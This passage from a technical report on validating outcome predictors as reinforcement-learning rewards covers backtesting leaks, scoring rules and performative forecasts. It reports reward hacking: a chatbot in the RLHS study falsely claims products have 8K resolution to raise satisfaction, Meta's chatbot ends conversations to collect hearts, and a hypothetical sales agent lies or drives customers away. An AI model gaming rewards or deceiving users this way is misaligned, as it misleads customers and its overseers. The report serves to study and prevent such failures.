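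The problem is worse when developers write the questions afterwards from news reports, because news is mostly about things that happened. One such question asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would ask this in advance, so a predictor can guess "yes" from the question itself. To measure how much such hints help, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on the questions alone. On four-option questions from one set, it was right up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. On yes-or-no questions that people had written for the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, its accuracy was only 55% and 59%, compared with 50% by chance.

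News reports also introduce *survivorship bias* into the question set. A company that shuts down in early 2025 gets little coverage afterwards, so the set includes few questions about its later revenue. A sales company can introduce the same bias by deleting the records of customers who stopped replying, because the remaining conversations then have a higher signing rate than the agent achieved. The backtest should therefore include every conversation that ended in the test month, and use only months for which both a "yes" and a "no" would be final by now.

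### Future-as-Label

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent most of these leaks in *Future-as-Label*, where they trained a language model to forecast news events. In this report's terms, their model is an outcome predictor, and its reward comes from real outcomes.

For each question, Turtel and colleagues froze a collection of news articles at a time t, dropping any with missing or ambiguous dates. From those articles alone, they generated a yes-or-no question about an event due to be settled later. The predictor received only material from before t. A separate model, the resolver, used later news to determine what had happened, without seeing the predictions, and stayed fixed during training. Writing the questions from old articles avoids the Detroit problem. However, they also discarded questions that the resolver could not answer with high confidence, which may favour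 events with plenty of later coverage.

They used GRPO to train Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions, with four forecasts per question. The table shows Brier scores on 500 new questions of the same kind and on 293 questions from Metaculus.

| Model | New questions | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.243 | 0.247 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven forecasts | 0.248 | 0.239 |
| Qwen3-235B, about seven times larger | 0.226 | 0.211 |
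| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.198 | 0.179 |

Calibration also improved, with the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies falling from 17 to 6 points on the new questions and from 22 to 10 on Metaculus.

The training forecasts run from 1 July 2024 to 30 January 2025, and the test forecasts start on 1 February. But some events took several weeks to resolve, so the training data may include outcomes from well into February. A developer on 1 February would not have had these outcomes, and they may bear on the test questions. This affects only the end of a seven-month training period, so it probably doesn't explain such a large gain. Turtel and colleagues recorded when each event was resolved, so they could check the effect by dropping the training questions that were still open on 1 February.

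### The best of many predictors

A backtest with no leaks can still mislead if the company uses it to choose among many predictors. Suppose the company tries 20 versions of f and tests each on 1,000 pairs of conversations in which one customer signed and the other did not. In the long run, every version would pick the right conversation 57% of the time. Over 1,000 pairs, chance typically moves each result by about 1.6 points. If these errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 60% on average, and the best of 100 would score about 61%. The winner will still average only 57% on new conversations.

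Real variants of a predictor tend to make similar errors, which reduces this effect. But the outcomes of conversations from the same period also depend on the same chance events, and adding more conversations from that period doesn't help. Paleka and colleagues show this with a series of biased coin flips, and the same applies to sales. Suppose either 40% or 20% of all customers will sign next quarter, with equal probability, depending on what a competitor does. The best forecast for each customer is 30%. Its expected Brier score is 0.25 in a good quarter and 0.17 in a bad one, or 0.21 on average. A predictor that always says 40% scores 0.24 in a good quarter and 0.20 in a bad one, which is worse on average at 0.22. Yet it beats the 30% forecast in every good quarter, and a predictor that always says 20% beats it in every bad quarter, so the 30% forecast never comes first if the company compares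 all three on a single quarter.

Testing a predictor on several separate periods makes it less likely to score well by luck. Each round needs a different test date as well as different outcomes, or the same unknown event may determine the results of every round.

The company should also keep a final period that it doesn't touch until it has chosen a predictor. Suppose it chooses using the July, August and September rounds. The last of those labels matured on 29 December, so the final period should start after that, for the same reason that training needs a gap. If the company uses January's conversations, the result is complete on 1 May. It can use this result only once. If the score is disappointing and the company changes f in response, it has fitted f to January too and needs another final period.

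Turtel and colleagues avoided the problem by making no choices based on held-out questions. They fixed the training procedure in advance and made exactly one pass through the data, in 160 training steps of 32 questions each.

### Episodes that no past policy produced

All the conversations in a backtest come from past policies, whether earlier agents or human salespeople. Suppose only 2 of the 1,000 conversations in July included the long free trial, for which f predicts 60% when the correct figure is 25%. The 35-point error on those two adds 0.07 points to the average prediction, far too little to notice. If training then leads the policy to offer everyone the long free trial, the average prediction will be 35 points too high.

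Giving those two conversations more weight wouldn't help much, because the signing rate among two customers can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If no past policy offered a free trial, there are no such conversations to weight.

The company can roughly estimate how well f predicts outcomes under a different policy by fitting it to conversations from human salespeople and testing it on those from the first agent. But nobody trained the salespeople or that agent to raise f's predictions, so their conversations don't contain the mistakes that such training would reinforce.

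## Scoring the predictions, and what the scores miss about rewards

A backtest gives the company a list of predictions and outcomes. For example, f might have given a conversation a 45% chance of leading to a contract, and no contract followed. The company can learn almost nothing about f from one such entry. To judge f, it needs a scoring rule, which turns each prediction and its outcome into a number. The company can then average these numbers over many conversations.

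### Proper scoring rules

Let p be the true chance that a customer signs, q the forecast, and Y the outcome, which is 1 or 0. The absolute error, |q − Y|, favours bad forecasts. If p is 0.3, the correct forecast of 0.3 has an expected error of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, while a forecast of 0 has one of 0.30. A predictor trained to minimize this error would learn to predict that none of these customers will sign.

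A scoring rule is *proper* if no forecast has a better expected score than the true probability, and *strictly proper* if every other forecast does worse. The Brier score, (q − Y)², is strictly proper. Its expected value is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right is the same for every forecast, and the second is zero only if q = p. Lower scores are better, so when p is 0.3, the correct forecast now does better than a forecast of 0, with an expected score of 0.21 compared with 0.30. If f's prediction serves as the reward, (q − p)² is also the squared error of that reward.

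The logarithmic score is log q if the customer signs and log(1 − q) otherwise, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and all others are negative. Its expected value is

p · log q + (1 − p) · log(1 − q)

The slope of this expression is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above p. The expected score therefore peaks at q = p.

The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If f gives a 0.1% chance that a customer will sign and the customer signs, the Brier score is 0.998, close to its maximum of 1. The log score (with natural logarithms) is −6.9, about the same as the total for ten forecasts of 50%, and if the forecast were exactly 0, it would be minus infinity. For this reason, Turtel and colleagues kept all probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999 when they used the log score as the reward for their forecasting model.

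The choice of score matters in their results. On their 500 new questions, the large model Qwen3-235B beat a constant forecast of 50% on the Brier score (0.226 against 0.250) but lost to it on the log score (−0.714 against −0.693). Taking the median of seven forecasts from the smaller model improved its log score from −0.717 to −0.705 but made its Brier score slightly worse. A few confident mistakes would explain both results.

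The log score suits rare outcomes, where the difference between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 matters. If the true chance is 1% and the forecast is 0.1%, the expected Brier score is worse by only 0.00008, the same as for a forecast of 50.9% when the true chance is 50%. The log score penalizes the first error nearly 90 times as much as the second. The Brier score is safer when some labels may be wrong, because a single contract filed under the wrong customer can't dominate the average. The Brier score is probably the better default for a sales agent with a signing rate of 30% and imperfect records.

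### Calibration and resolution

A Brier score of 0.193 means little on its own, because some outcomes are harder to predict than others. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the average score into three parts. Group the conversations by their prediction, and let q_k be the prediction in group k, o_k the share of that group that signed, w_k the group's share of all conversations, and ō the overall signing rate. Then

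Brier score = Σ w_k (q_k − o_k)² − Σ w_k (o_k − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The first sum measures miscalibration, the gap between predictions and observed frequencies. The second is resolution, which measures how far the groups' signing rates differ from the overall rate. The last term is the uncertainty in the outcomes themselves. The formula is exact if every conversation in a group has the same prediction. Here is an example with 1,000 conversations, 300 of which led to a contract:

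| Prediction | Conversations | Signed | Miscalibration | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 60 (15%) | 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.001 | 0.4 × 0.15² = 0.009 |
| 30% | 300 | 90 (30%) | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 300 | 150 (50%) | 0.3 × 0.10² = 0.003 | 0.3 × 0.20² = 0.012 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 0.004 | 0.021 |

The uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the Brier score is 0.004 − 0.021 + 0.21 = 0.193. A predictor that gave every customer 30% would be perfectly calibrated but have no resolution, and would score 0.21. f's score is about 8% lower. Changing f's 10% predictions to 15% and its 60% predictions to 50% would fix the calibration and lower the score to 0.189. Any further improvement would require telling customers apart better.

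For a fair comparison, the base rate should be one the company knew on the test date. The predictions can also be compared with a stronger reference, such as the human forecasts that Zhang and Stadie used.

Many papers also report the expected calibration error, the average gap between prediction and frequency, weighted by group size. In the table it is 0.4 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 5 points. It ignores resolution, so a constant forecast of the base rate gets a perfect score. Because it can't be negative, chance alone pushes it above zero. Turtel and colleagues used ten groups. With 500 questions spread evenly over them, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show an error of about 4.5 points, so the 6 points they measured after training may be mostly noise.

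### A better forecaster can be a worse reward

All these measures compare predictions with outcomes across the whole set of conversations, but GRPO and similar methods use only the differences in reward between attempts at the same task.

Suppose the policy makes two attempts at each of two tasks, A and B, and there are two candidate predictors, P and Q.

| Attempt | True chance | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
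| A, first | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| A, second | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| B, first | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| B, second | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Expected Brier score | 0.185 | 0.1875 | 0.225 |

P scores almost as well as the true probabilities, and Q scores much worse. But P gives both attempts at a task the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing. With Q, the better attempt at each task has an advantage of +0.05 and the worse one −0.05, exactly as with the true probabilities.

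P also scores better than Q on Murphy's decomposition. It is perfectly calibrated, and its resolution is 0.0625, compared with 0.045 for Q. All of P's resolution comes from distinguishing task A from task B. P scores better even on a ranking test if the test pools the tasks. A randomly chosen success gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure 75% of the time with P and 72.5% with Q, counting ties as half.

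Splitting the error into two parts shows why. For each task, the first part is the error in the average prediction, and the second is the error in each attempt's distance from that average. The mean of (q − p)² is the sum of the mean squares of the two parts.

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the task averages | 0 | 0.04 |
| Error within tasks | 0.0025 | 0 |

The Brier score counts both parts, but the policy's update depends only on the second. Real predictors may well resemble P, because recognizing the customer can improve the Brier score a lot, just as recognizing the kind of ad helps predict click-through rates.

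### Measuring what the policy learns from

The most direct test is within-task ranking, which measures how often the predictor correctly orders two attempts at the same task. If outcomes are yes or no, only pairs with one success and one failure are informative, and chance limits the score. For task A, the first attempt succeeds and the second fails with probability 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the reverse happens with probability 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The better attempt is therefore the one that succeeds in only 0.24/0.38, or 63%, of the informative pairs, and the figure is the same for task B. Q would score 63%, the best possible result, and P would score 50%.

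Ranking ignores how far apart the predictions are. A third predictor, R, gives predictions of 0.751, 0.749, 0.251 and 0.249. It orders both pairs correctly and has a slightly better Brier score than P, but its advantages are one fiftieth of the correct size. Dividing by the spread within each group, as GRPO does, would restore them. It would also inflate meaningless differences, so a group with predictions of 0.300 and 0.301 would produce updates as large as one with 0.20 and 0.40.

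To test the size as well, the company can compare the predicted difference between two attempts with the actual difference in outcomes, and square the error. If the two outcomes are independent, the expected value is

p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + [(q₁ − q₂) − (p₁ − p₂)]²

This score is lowest when the predicted difference is correct, even if both predictions are off by the same amount. It is 0.38 for P and 0.37 for Q. The gap is small because most of the score comes from noise in the outcomes, so the test needs many pairs.

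A sales company may not have any such pairs, since it can't hold the same conversation with a customer twice. AdLlama's reward model could learn from pairs because thousands of people saw each ad. But if the company once chose at random whether to offer customers a discount or a trial, it can compare the two groups, which were similar on average. Suppose 25% of the discount group and 40% of the trial group eventually signed, while f's average predictions were 30% and 32%. The predicted difference is then 2 points instead of 15, and f would reward the policy far too little for offering the trial. This comparison checks only the choice between discount and trial. It doesn't test how well f evaluates the rest of the conversation.

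#### Errors at the top

The company should also check the highest-scored attempts separately, because training makes them more common. It can take the top-scored attempt at each task and compare the average prediction for those attempts with their success rate. Suppose four attempts each have a true chance of success of 35%, and f's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the four predictions is then about 10 points too high on average, even though f has no overall bias.

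In *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026), Kong, Xu and colleagues built a reward model that scores a robot's planned movements before the robot makes them, based on a generated video of what would happen. They tested it on 384 simulated starting positions with five candidate movements each. It ordered 57.8% of pairs correctly and picked a best candidate 33.1% of the time. With a video of the real movement instead, it picked a best candidate 50.5% of the time, so much of the error came from having to predict the outcome.

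Kong and colleagues then trained a second model, an auditor, to recognize candidates with high predictions and poor results. They used the selected movements as examples for the robot's policy to imitate. Adding the auditor raised the policy's success rate by 1.47 percentage points, to 76.25%. The gain is modest, and the policy did not learn from rewards. The auditor also needed thousands of simulated movements with known results, and a company whose outcomes take 90 days to arrive would have to wait for those results.

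Errors among the lowest predictions matter less. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) used a simplified model of a policy to show that training generally makes attempts with rewards below the policy's average less probable, so misordering them makes little difference. In the earlier group of four emails, with predictions of 0.20, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.55, the first two emails would still become less probable if their predictions were swapped. The exception is an excellent attempt that the predictor puts below the average, because the policy then learns to avoid it.

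They also found that some reward errors help. In one simulation, the best answer had a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer had 0.8, and all others had −1. If the policy rarely gave the best answer at the start, it first settled on the mediocre one and stayed there for a long time. When the researchers wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1 too, the policy went straight to the best one. A sales agent with a common, adequate pitch and a rare, excellent one might get stuck in the same way, even if f is exactly right about both.

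### Which tests predict how good the policy will be

Researchers have tested these ideas by training policies on many reward models and checking which measures predicted the results. Although the algorithms are the same, most of this work concerns chatbots, where the reward model predicts which answer people would prefer, so the outcome does not arrive late.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, measured how often a reward model picks the one correct answer out of four. They also used 113 reward models for best-of-N sampling, which involves no training. A language model wrote 16 answers, and the reward model chose one. Accuracy on the benchmark correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers.

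Malik and colleagues then trained policies with PPO on 17 of the reward models. Reward models with very low benchmark scores produced poor policies. Those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, unless the reward model started from a different language model than the policy or had learned from different kinds of prompts. In those cases the results dropped sharply, even for some of the top scorers. The researchers conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) had already reported that accuracy predicts the results of best-of-N sampling better than those of PPO. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, also finds that correctness scores are not enough to predict the results of reinforcement learning.

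The spread of the rewards is part of the explanation. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that if a reward model gives nearly the same reward to all the answers a policy is likely to produce, training is slow even if the ranking is perfect. The minimum time to reach a given improvement scales with the inverse cube root of the reward variance, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum ten times longer. The spread doesn't matter for best-of-N sampling, because the top answer stays the same as long as the ranking does.

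To test this, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from a standard dataset. They added a sixth with a perfect ranking but compressed differences, much like R. They used another reward model as the ground truth. The table shows how well each measure correlated with the policy's true improvement after one pass through the training prompts.

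| Measure | Correlation with true improvement |
|---|---|
| Variance of the rewards on the policy's answers | 0.83 |
| Ranking accuracy on the policy's answers | −0.28 |
| Ranking accuracy on the standard dataset | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

The negative correlations don't mean that accuracy is harmful, because they come from only six reward models, and the artificial one, which combines perfect accuracy with slow training, has a large influence. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship depends on which reward models are compared. A large spread isn't enough either. In another of their experiments, training with the reward model that had the largest spread raised that model's scores the most but not the true reward, because the model was inaccurate.

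The same experiment shows that the choice of test attempts can change which predictor scores higher. The reward model trained only on the standard dataset was right on 76.2% of pairs from that dataset but only 58.7% of pairs from the policy. The one trained only on the policy's answers was right on 63.0% of the dataset pairs and 66.0% of the policy pairs. A company that backtests on conversations from human salespeople could likewise choose the wrong predictor.

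Shang and colleagues, from the same group at Princeton, tried to improve ranking accuracy as a measure by ignoring mistakes that should be harmless, those where the predictor scores all the worse answers below the policy's average. They trained four small language models on 13 reward models each. The new measure usually predicted the true improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that adapt to individual users, claims a higher correlation with trained policies than other benchmarks, which fits the finding that a test should resemble the intended use.

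Another approach is to limit the damage from errors during training. If an attempt scores close to the average, a small error can flip the sign of its advantage and push the policy in the wrong direction. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that gives such attempts less weight. With a small language model that writes summaries, the method had a win rate of 60%, compared with 21% for a standard variant of GRPO. Weighting each attempt by the size of its advantage alone reached 54%, so most of the benefit came from giving more weight to large predicted differences than to small ones.

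The sales company can therefore use a backtest to rule out bad predictors, but not to choose reliably among decent ones. If two predictors both rank attempts reasonably well, the evidence so far gives little reason to expect the slightly more accurate one to produce the better agent.

### When the level of the prediction matters

Q is a perfect reward only when the company compares attempts at the same task. Some algorithms make one attempt per task and compare its reward with the batch average. Q's errors then make the updates noisier but don't change their average direction, because the errors are the same for every attempt at a task and the policy doesn't affect which task it gets.

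That changes if the policy can choose whether to approach a customer of type A or type B. Suppose approaching A carries a reward penalty 0.2 larger than approaching B. The true average chances are 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, so A is still the better choice. Training on P would teach the agent to approach A, but Q's averages are 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B, so training on Q would teach it to approach B.

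Decisions based on a fixed threshold also require predicted probabilities at the correct level. If the company offers a free pilot project to every customer with at least a 65% chance of signing, both attempts at task A qualify. The company would offer the pilot in both cases if it used P, and in neither if it used Q.

When the agent weighs costs against benefits within a single task, the size of the differences between predictions matters, but their overall level doesn't. Suppose a contract is worth $10,000, and an extra product demonstration costs $800 and raises the chance of a contract from 70% to 80%. The demonstration gains $1,000 on average, which is more than it costs. A predictor that ranks correctly but shows only half the difference would put the gain at $500, and the policy would learn to skip the demonstration. Similarly, if the predicted differences are too small, a penalty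 in the training objective, such as AdLlama's penalty on length, has more influence than the developers intended.

Miscalibration is often easy to correct. If the conversations that f rates at 60% lead to a contract half the time, the company can replace 60% with 50%. But recalibration still gives the same value to any two attempts that had the same prediction, so it can't make P useful as a reward.

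### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

The argument that the Brier score is proper assumes p is fixed. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces this assumption to McCarthy, who stated explicitly in a 1956 paper that the forecaster can't influence the event. The sales predictor gives its forecast after the conversation ends, but the customer still has 90 days to sign. If account managers see the forecasts and spend more time on customers with high ones, the forecast changes the outcome.

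Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied what happens then. In their simplest example, the true chance depends on the forecast q in a straight line:

p(q) = p* + α(q − p*)

Here α measures the influence of the forecast, and p* is the one forecast that equals the true chance that results from it, called a *fixed point*. Suppose p* is 0.30 and α is 0.2, so a forecast 10 points higher makes the customer 2 points more likely to sign. A forecast of 0.30 is correct and has an expected Brier score of 0.21. But a forecast of 0.233 lowers the true chance to 0.287 and has a better expected score, 0.207, even though it is more than 5 points too low.

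The score improves because outcomes are easier to predict when their probability is further from 50%. Forecasting too low makes the customer more likely to say no, which improves the score more than the forecast's error worsens it. With α at 0.4, the best-scoring forecast is 0, although 18% of the customers would still sign.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper score has this problem in some situations. For yes-or-no outcomes, they can design scores that keep the error as small as desired if the forecast's influence is limited. But these scores are impractical because they make accuracy far more important at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) also shows that proper scores can reward manipulation, and proposes a simple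 class of scores that discourages it in his model.

The problem arises only if training accounts for the predictor's influence on outcomes. Ordinary fitting treats past outcomes as given. In the example with α = 0.2, if the company starts with a forecast of 0.50, 34% of those customers sign. It then refits f to predict 0.34, after which 30.8% sign, and the next forecast is nearly correct. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated fitting of this kind leads to fixed points under suitable conditions. When the outcome takes 90 days to observe, each round takes at least a quarter.

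A fixed point can still be a bad result. In another of their examples, a newspaper publishes the chance of a run on a bank, and readers withdraw their money if it is high. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each lead to a run with the stated probability. If the newspaper repeatedly refitted its forecast, it would end at 10% after starting just below 60%, and at 90% after starting just above. Both final forecasts are perfectly calibrated and have the same expected Brier score, but the 90% forecast makes a bank run likely.

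The incentive is strongest when the forecaster can also affect the outcome. Turtel and colleagues could safely reward their model for accurate forecasts because the events had already happened. If the sales company rewarded its agent for accurately forecasting its own sales, the agent could get a perfect Brier score by driving every customer away and predicting that none would sign.

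## What happens to a predictor's accuracy when a policy is trained on it

Suppose the sales company's backtest has no leaks and f ranks attempts at the same task reasonably well. That evidence comes only from conversations that nobody had optimized for high predictions. Once training starts, the policy changes in whatever way raises f(x), and f can become less accurate in four ways.

### Conversations unlike the old ones

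Suppose past salespeople offered discounts of up to 10%, and the signing rate rose steadily from 30% with no discount to 40% with the largest one. A linear predictor fits these data perfectly and predicts a signing rate of 70% for a 40% discount, but the real rate might level off at 45% because the remaining customers don't need the product. The predictor gives higher rewards for larger discounts, so a policy trained on it soon offers discounts larger than any in the data.

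Ten times as many old conversations wouldn't help, because they would cover the same range of discounts. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) makes the general argument. If a predictor is too simple to match the truth everywhere, fitting it produces the version that is most accurate on average over the training episodes. After the first policy update, a different version is typically most accurate on the current policy's episodes. Training may therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited labels.

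In one toy problem, each action is a point on a plane and the reward model is a tiny neural network. The network ranked actions well near the starting policy, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved away. The true reward improved at first and then got worse.

### Attempts that look better than they are

In the earlier example with four equally good attempts, the top prediction was about 0.10 too high on average. With eight attempts and the same independent errors, which have a standard deviation σ of 0.1, it is about 0.14 too high, because the largest of eight draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.42 on average. The overestimate keeps growing with the number of attempts, though ever more slowly:

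| Equally good attempts | Average overestimate of the top one |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.14 |
| 16 | 0.18 |
| 64 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 |

Real attempts differ in quality. If their true chances are also normally distributed, with a standard deviation τ of 0.05, the share of a predicted advantage that is real is on average

τ² / (τ² + σ²) = 0.0025 / 0.0125 = 20%

If f is used to choose the best of eight attempts, the chosen attempt's prediction is then about 16 points above the average prediction, but the attempt itself is only about 3 points better than average.

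Over thousands of updates, purely random errors tend to cancel, because they favour one wording now and another later. But a frozen predictor gives the same text the same prediction every time, so its errors are dangerous when they are tied to something the policy can repeat. For example, if f overrates emails that mention a deadline, that error pushes the policy towards mentioning deadlines in every update that compares such an email with others.

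Noise unrelated to quality reduces the gain from training but doesn't turn it into a loss. The signing rate falls only if f gives high predictions to conversations that are worse than average, like the ones with long free trials, where f predicted a 60% chance of signing but only 25% of customers signed.

### Correlations that the policy cannot use

Suppose salespeople discussed a start date with 20% of their customers, mostly those who had already decided to buy. The signing rate was 80% among these customers and 17.5% among the rest, which gives the usual 30% overall. A predictor that learns this pattern is perfectly calibrated on the old conversations. A policy trained on the predictor learns to bring up a start date with everyone. The average prediction rises to 80%, but the signing rate stays at 30% because discussing a start date doesn't persuade anyone to sign.

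Unlike the 40% discount, start dates are common in the old data, and f's predictions are accurate for the conversations that contain them. But f estimates how often customers signed after such conversations, while training the policy requires an estimate of how often they would sign if the agent chose to mention a date. More data of the same kind can't provide that estimate. The company would have to bring up start dates with randomly chosen customers and see whether more of them sign.

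### Evidence that the policy writes itself

The policy writes half of every conversation that f takes as input. Suppose the agent falsely tells customers that the software works with their accounting system. They sound delighted, and f predicts a 60% chance that they will sign, but most discover the truth within the 90 days and don't. Delight was good evidence that a customer would sign in the old conversations because salespeople rarely lied to produce it.

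*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows this failure in a simulated shop. A chatbot had access to the features and prices of three products. A larger language model played a customer who had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about the products. The customer rated the service at the end of the conversation. This rating is partly a prediction of how well the purchase will turn out.

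The researchers scored the real result separately. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid, so the maximum was 1. They then trained the chatbot with PPO on a reward model fitted to the customers' preferences. Satisfaction rose steadily while the true score fell below zero. In one example, the trained chatbot claimed that two of the three televisions had 8K resolution when none did.

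In the other version of the experiment, the simulated customer learned how the purchase had turned out before giving feedback. Satisfaction and the true score now rose together. Misleading the customer no longer improved the feedback, because the simulated outcome depended on the actual product, not the chatbot's description of it. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulation is inaccurate, though a policy might still learn to steer customers toward purchases whose outcomes the simulator overestimates.

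They also tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, who made imaginary purchases with assigned requirements:

| Feedback used in training | Rating after the conversation (1–5) | Rating after learning the outcome | True score | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After the simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The chatbots' ratings after the conversation are nearly identical, so they would not have shown which chatbot was misleading people. Real shoppers can check a product's specifications elsewhere, so the harm may be smaller outside the experiment. The human test did not include an untrained chatbot, so the evidence of a decline during training comes only from the simulations.

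The sales company could give f inputs that the policy can't write, such as the product's specifications and the customer's requirements. A false claim about the accounting system would then at least be detectable.

### Love reactions at Meta

Han and colleagues backtested a reward model on whole chatbot versions and, after it passed, trained policies on it. Users of Meta's chatbot give a heart, called a Love reaction, to about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained the reward model on a million examples to predict these reactions. They used it to score ten chatbot versions' answers to the same 10,000 prompts, then compared each version's average score with the change in Love reactions when Meta had tested that version on users. The correlation was 0.95. None of the ten versions had been optimized directly for Love reactions.

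Next they trained three new versions with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on the Love score. Each version answered at least a million prompts in a randomized live test. The table compares the relative increase in the average Love score with the increase in actual reactions.

| Weight on Love score | Increase in Love score | Increase in live reactions | 95% interval |
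|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18% | 9.7% | 0.7% to 18.7% |
| 0.3 | 33% | 28% | 18.7% to 37.4% |

Both score increases are larger than the live increases, as expected after training on the score, but both fall within the intervals. The comparison is rough because 10% of the messages in the reward model's training data had a Love reaction. The true intervals are probably wider, since the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can send several.

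The predictor stayed fairly accurate for Love reactions, but training on it lowered the average helpfulness score by about 4% with the smaller weight and 16% with the larger one. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and had a more cheerful tone. Reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

The version with the larger weight also began to end conversations for no reason, with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because users often react when a pleasant conversation is ending anyway. The share of messages with "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the smaller weight and 2.8% with the larger one. In some conversations, the chatbot repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

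These farewells can't explain much of the 28% gain. Even if adding "bye" doubled a message's chance of a heart, putting it in an extra 2% of messages would raise the overall rate by only about 2%. Most of the gain probably came from the warmer tone.

#### What the backtest validated

The correlation of 0.95 supports only the claim that a model's average score predicts whether users will give it more hearts, at least among models that differ for reasons other than being trained on that score. It was measured on just ten models, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.80 to 0.99.

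An average over 10,000 prompts doesn't show that the reward model can compare two answers to the same prompt. Errors can cancel out in the average, but training uses individual answers. Han and colleagues also checked individual messages from a later period and found that a message with a heart scored higher than one without 85% of the time. But those messages came from different conversations, so the reward model could do well by recognizing friendly conversations, regardless of the answer.

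The backtest also did not include a model trained to raise the score. Han and colleagues write that the correlation lets them judge an arbitrary new language model before release. Their live test is better evidence about models trained on Love scores, but it covers only two such models. They recommend combining the score with separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because the score alone mainly measures positive tone.

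Hearts are also a proxy for Meta's goal of satisfied users who come back. Among new users, a 10-point higher ratio of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is again a correlation in past data. A chatbot that ends conversations early may get hearts while losing users. Han and colleagues leave training on retention for future work and note that such long-term signals can be much harder to predict.

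### One predictor, four training algorithms

The Kuaishou advertising experiments come closer to the sales agent's situation, because their outcome takes seven days to arrive. The table adds two algorithms to the earlier comparison between SAGE and DRPO, the algorithm Zhang and colleagues designed. All four used the same frozen predictor. The researchers call their composite measure lifetime value, although it covers only seven days.

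| Algorithm | Ad revenue, day 1 | Ad revenue, 7 days | Lifetime value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | +0.757% | −0.911% | −0.049% |
| SKILLRL | −1.547% | −0.430% | +0.004% |
| SkillOpt | −0.515% | +0.548% | +0.024% |
| DRPO | +0.644% | +0.960% | +0.052% |

Two other predictors, used with the same algorithm, DRPO, produced gains of 0.005% and 0.015%. In these tests, the choice of algorithm therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of predictor, which a backtest of the predictor alone could not have shown.

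Zhang and colleagues give no confidence intervals or significance tests for these figures. They call a gain of more than 0.01% meaningful in practice, but this is a judgement about business value and doesn't show that a gain of that size exceeds noise. The spread between periods is also wider than the gap between DRPO and SkillOpt.

DRPO differs from GRPO in three ways. It compares each attempt with the group's median instead of its mean, which reduces the influence of extreme predictions. It also compares each attempt with a control group in the same live experiment, and it penalizes large edits to the instruction document. In a separate test, DRPO raised lifetime value by 0.021%, while plain GRPO lowered it by 0.069%. DRPO without the edit penalty lowered it by 0.018%. These results are consistent with the idea that cautious algorithms exploit a predictor's errors less, but the evidence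 is weak because the effects are small and have no confidence intervals.

The researchers also compared predicted and actual lifetime value in four groups of users. The average error was below 0.005 points in three of them. In the fourth, which makes up 41% of users, the largest errors were about 0.025 points in either direction. If these figures are on the same scale as the table, the predictor's largest errors were about half as large as the best gain.

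### Observed feedback instead of predictions

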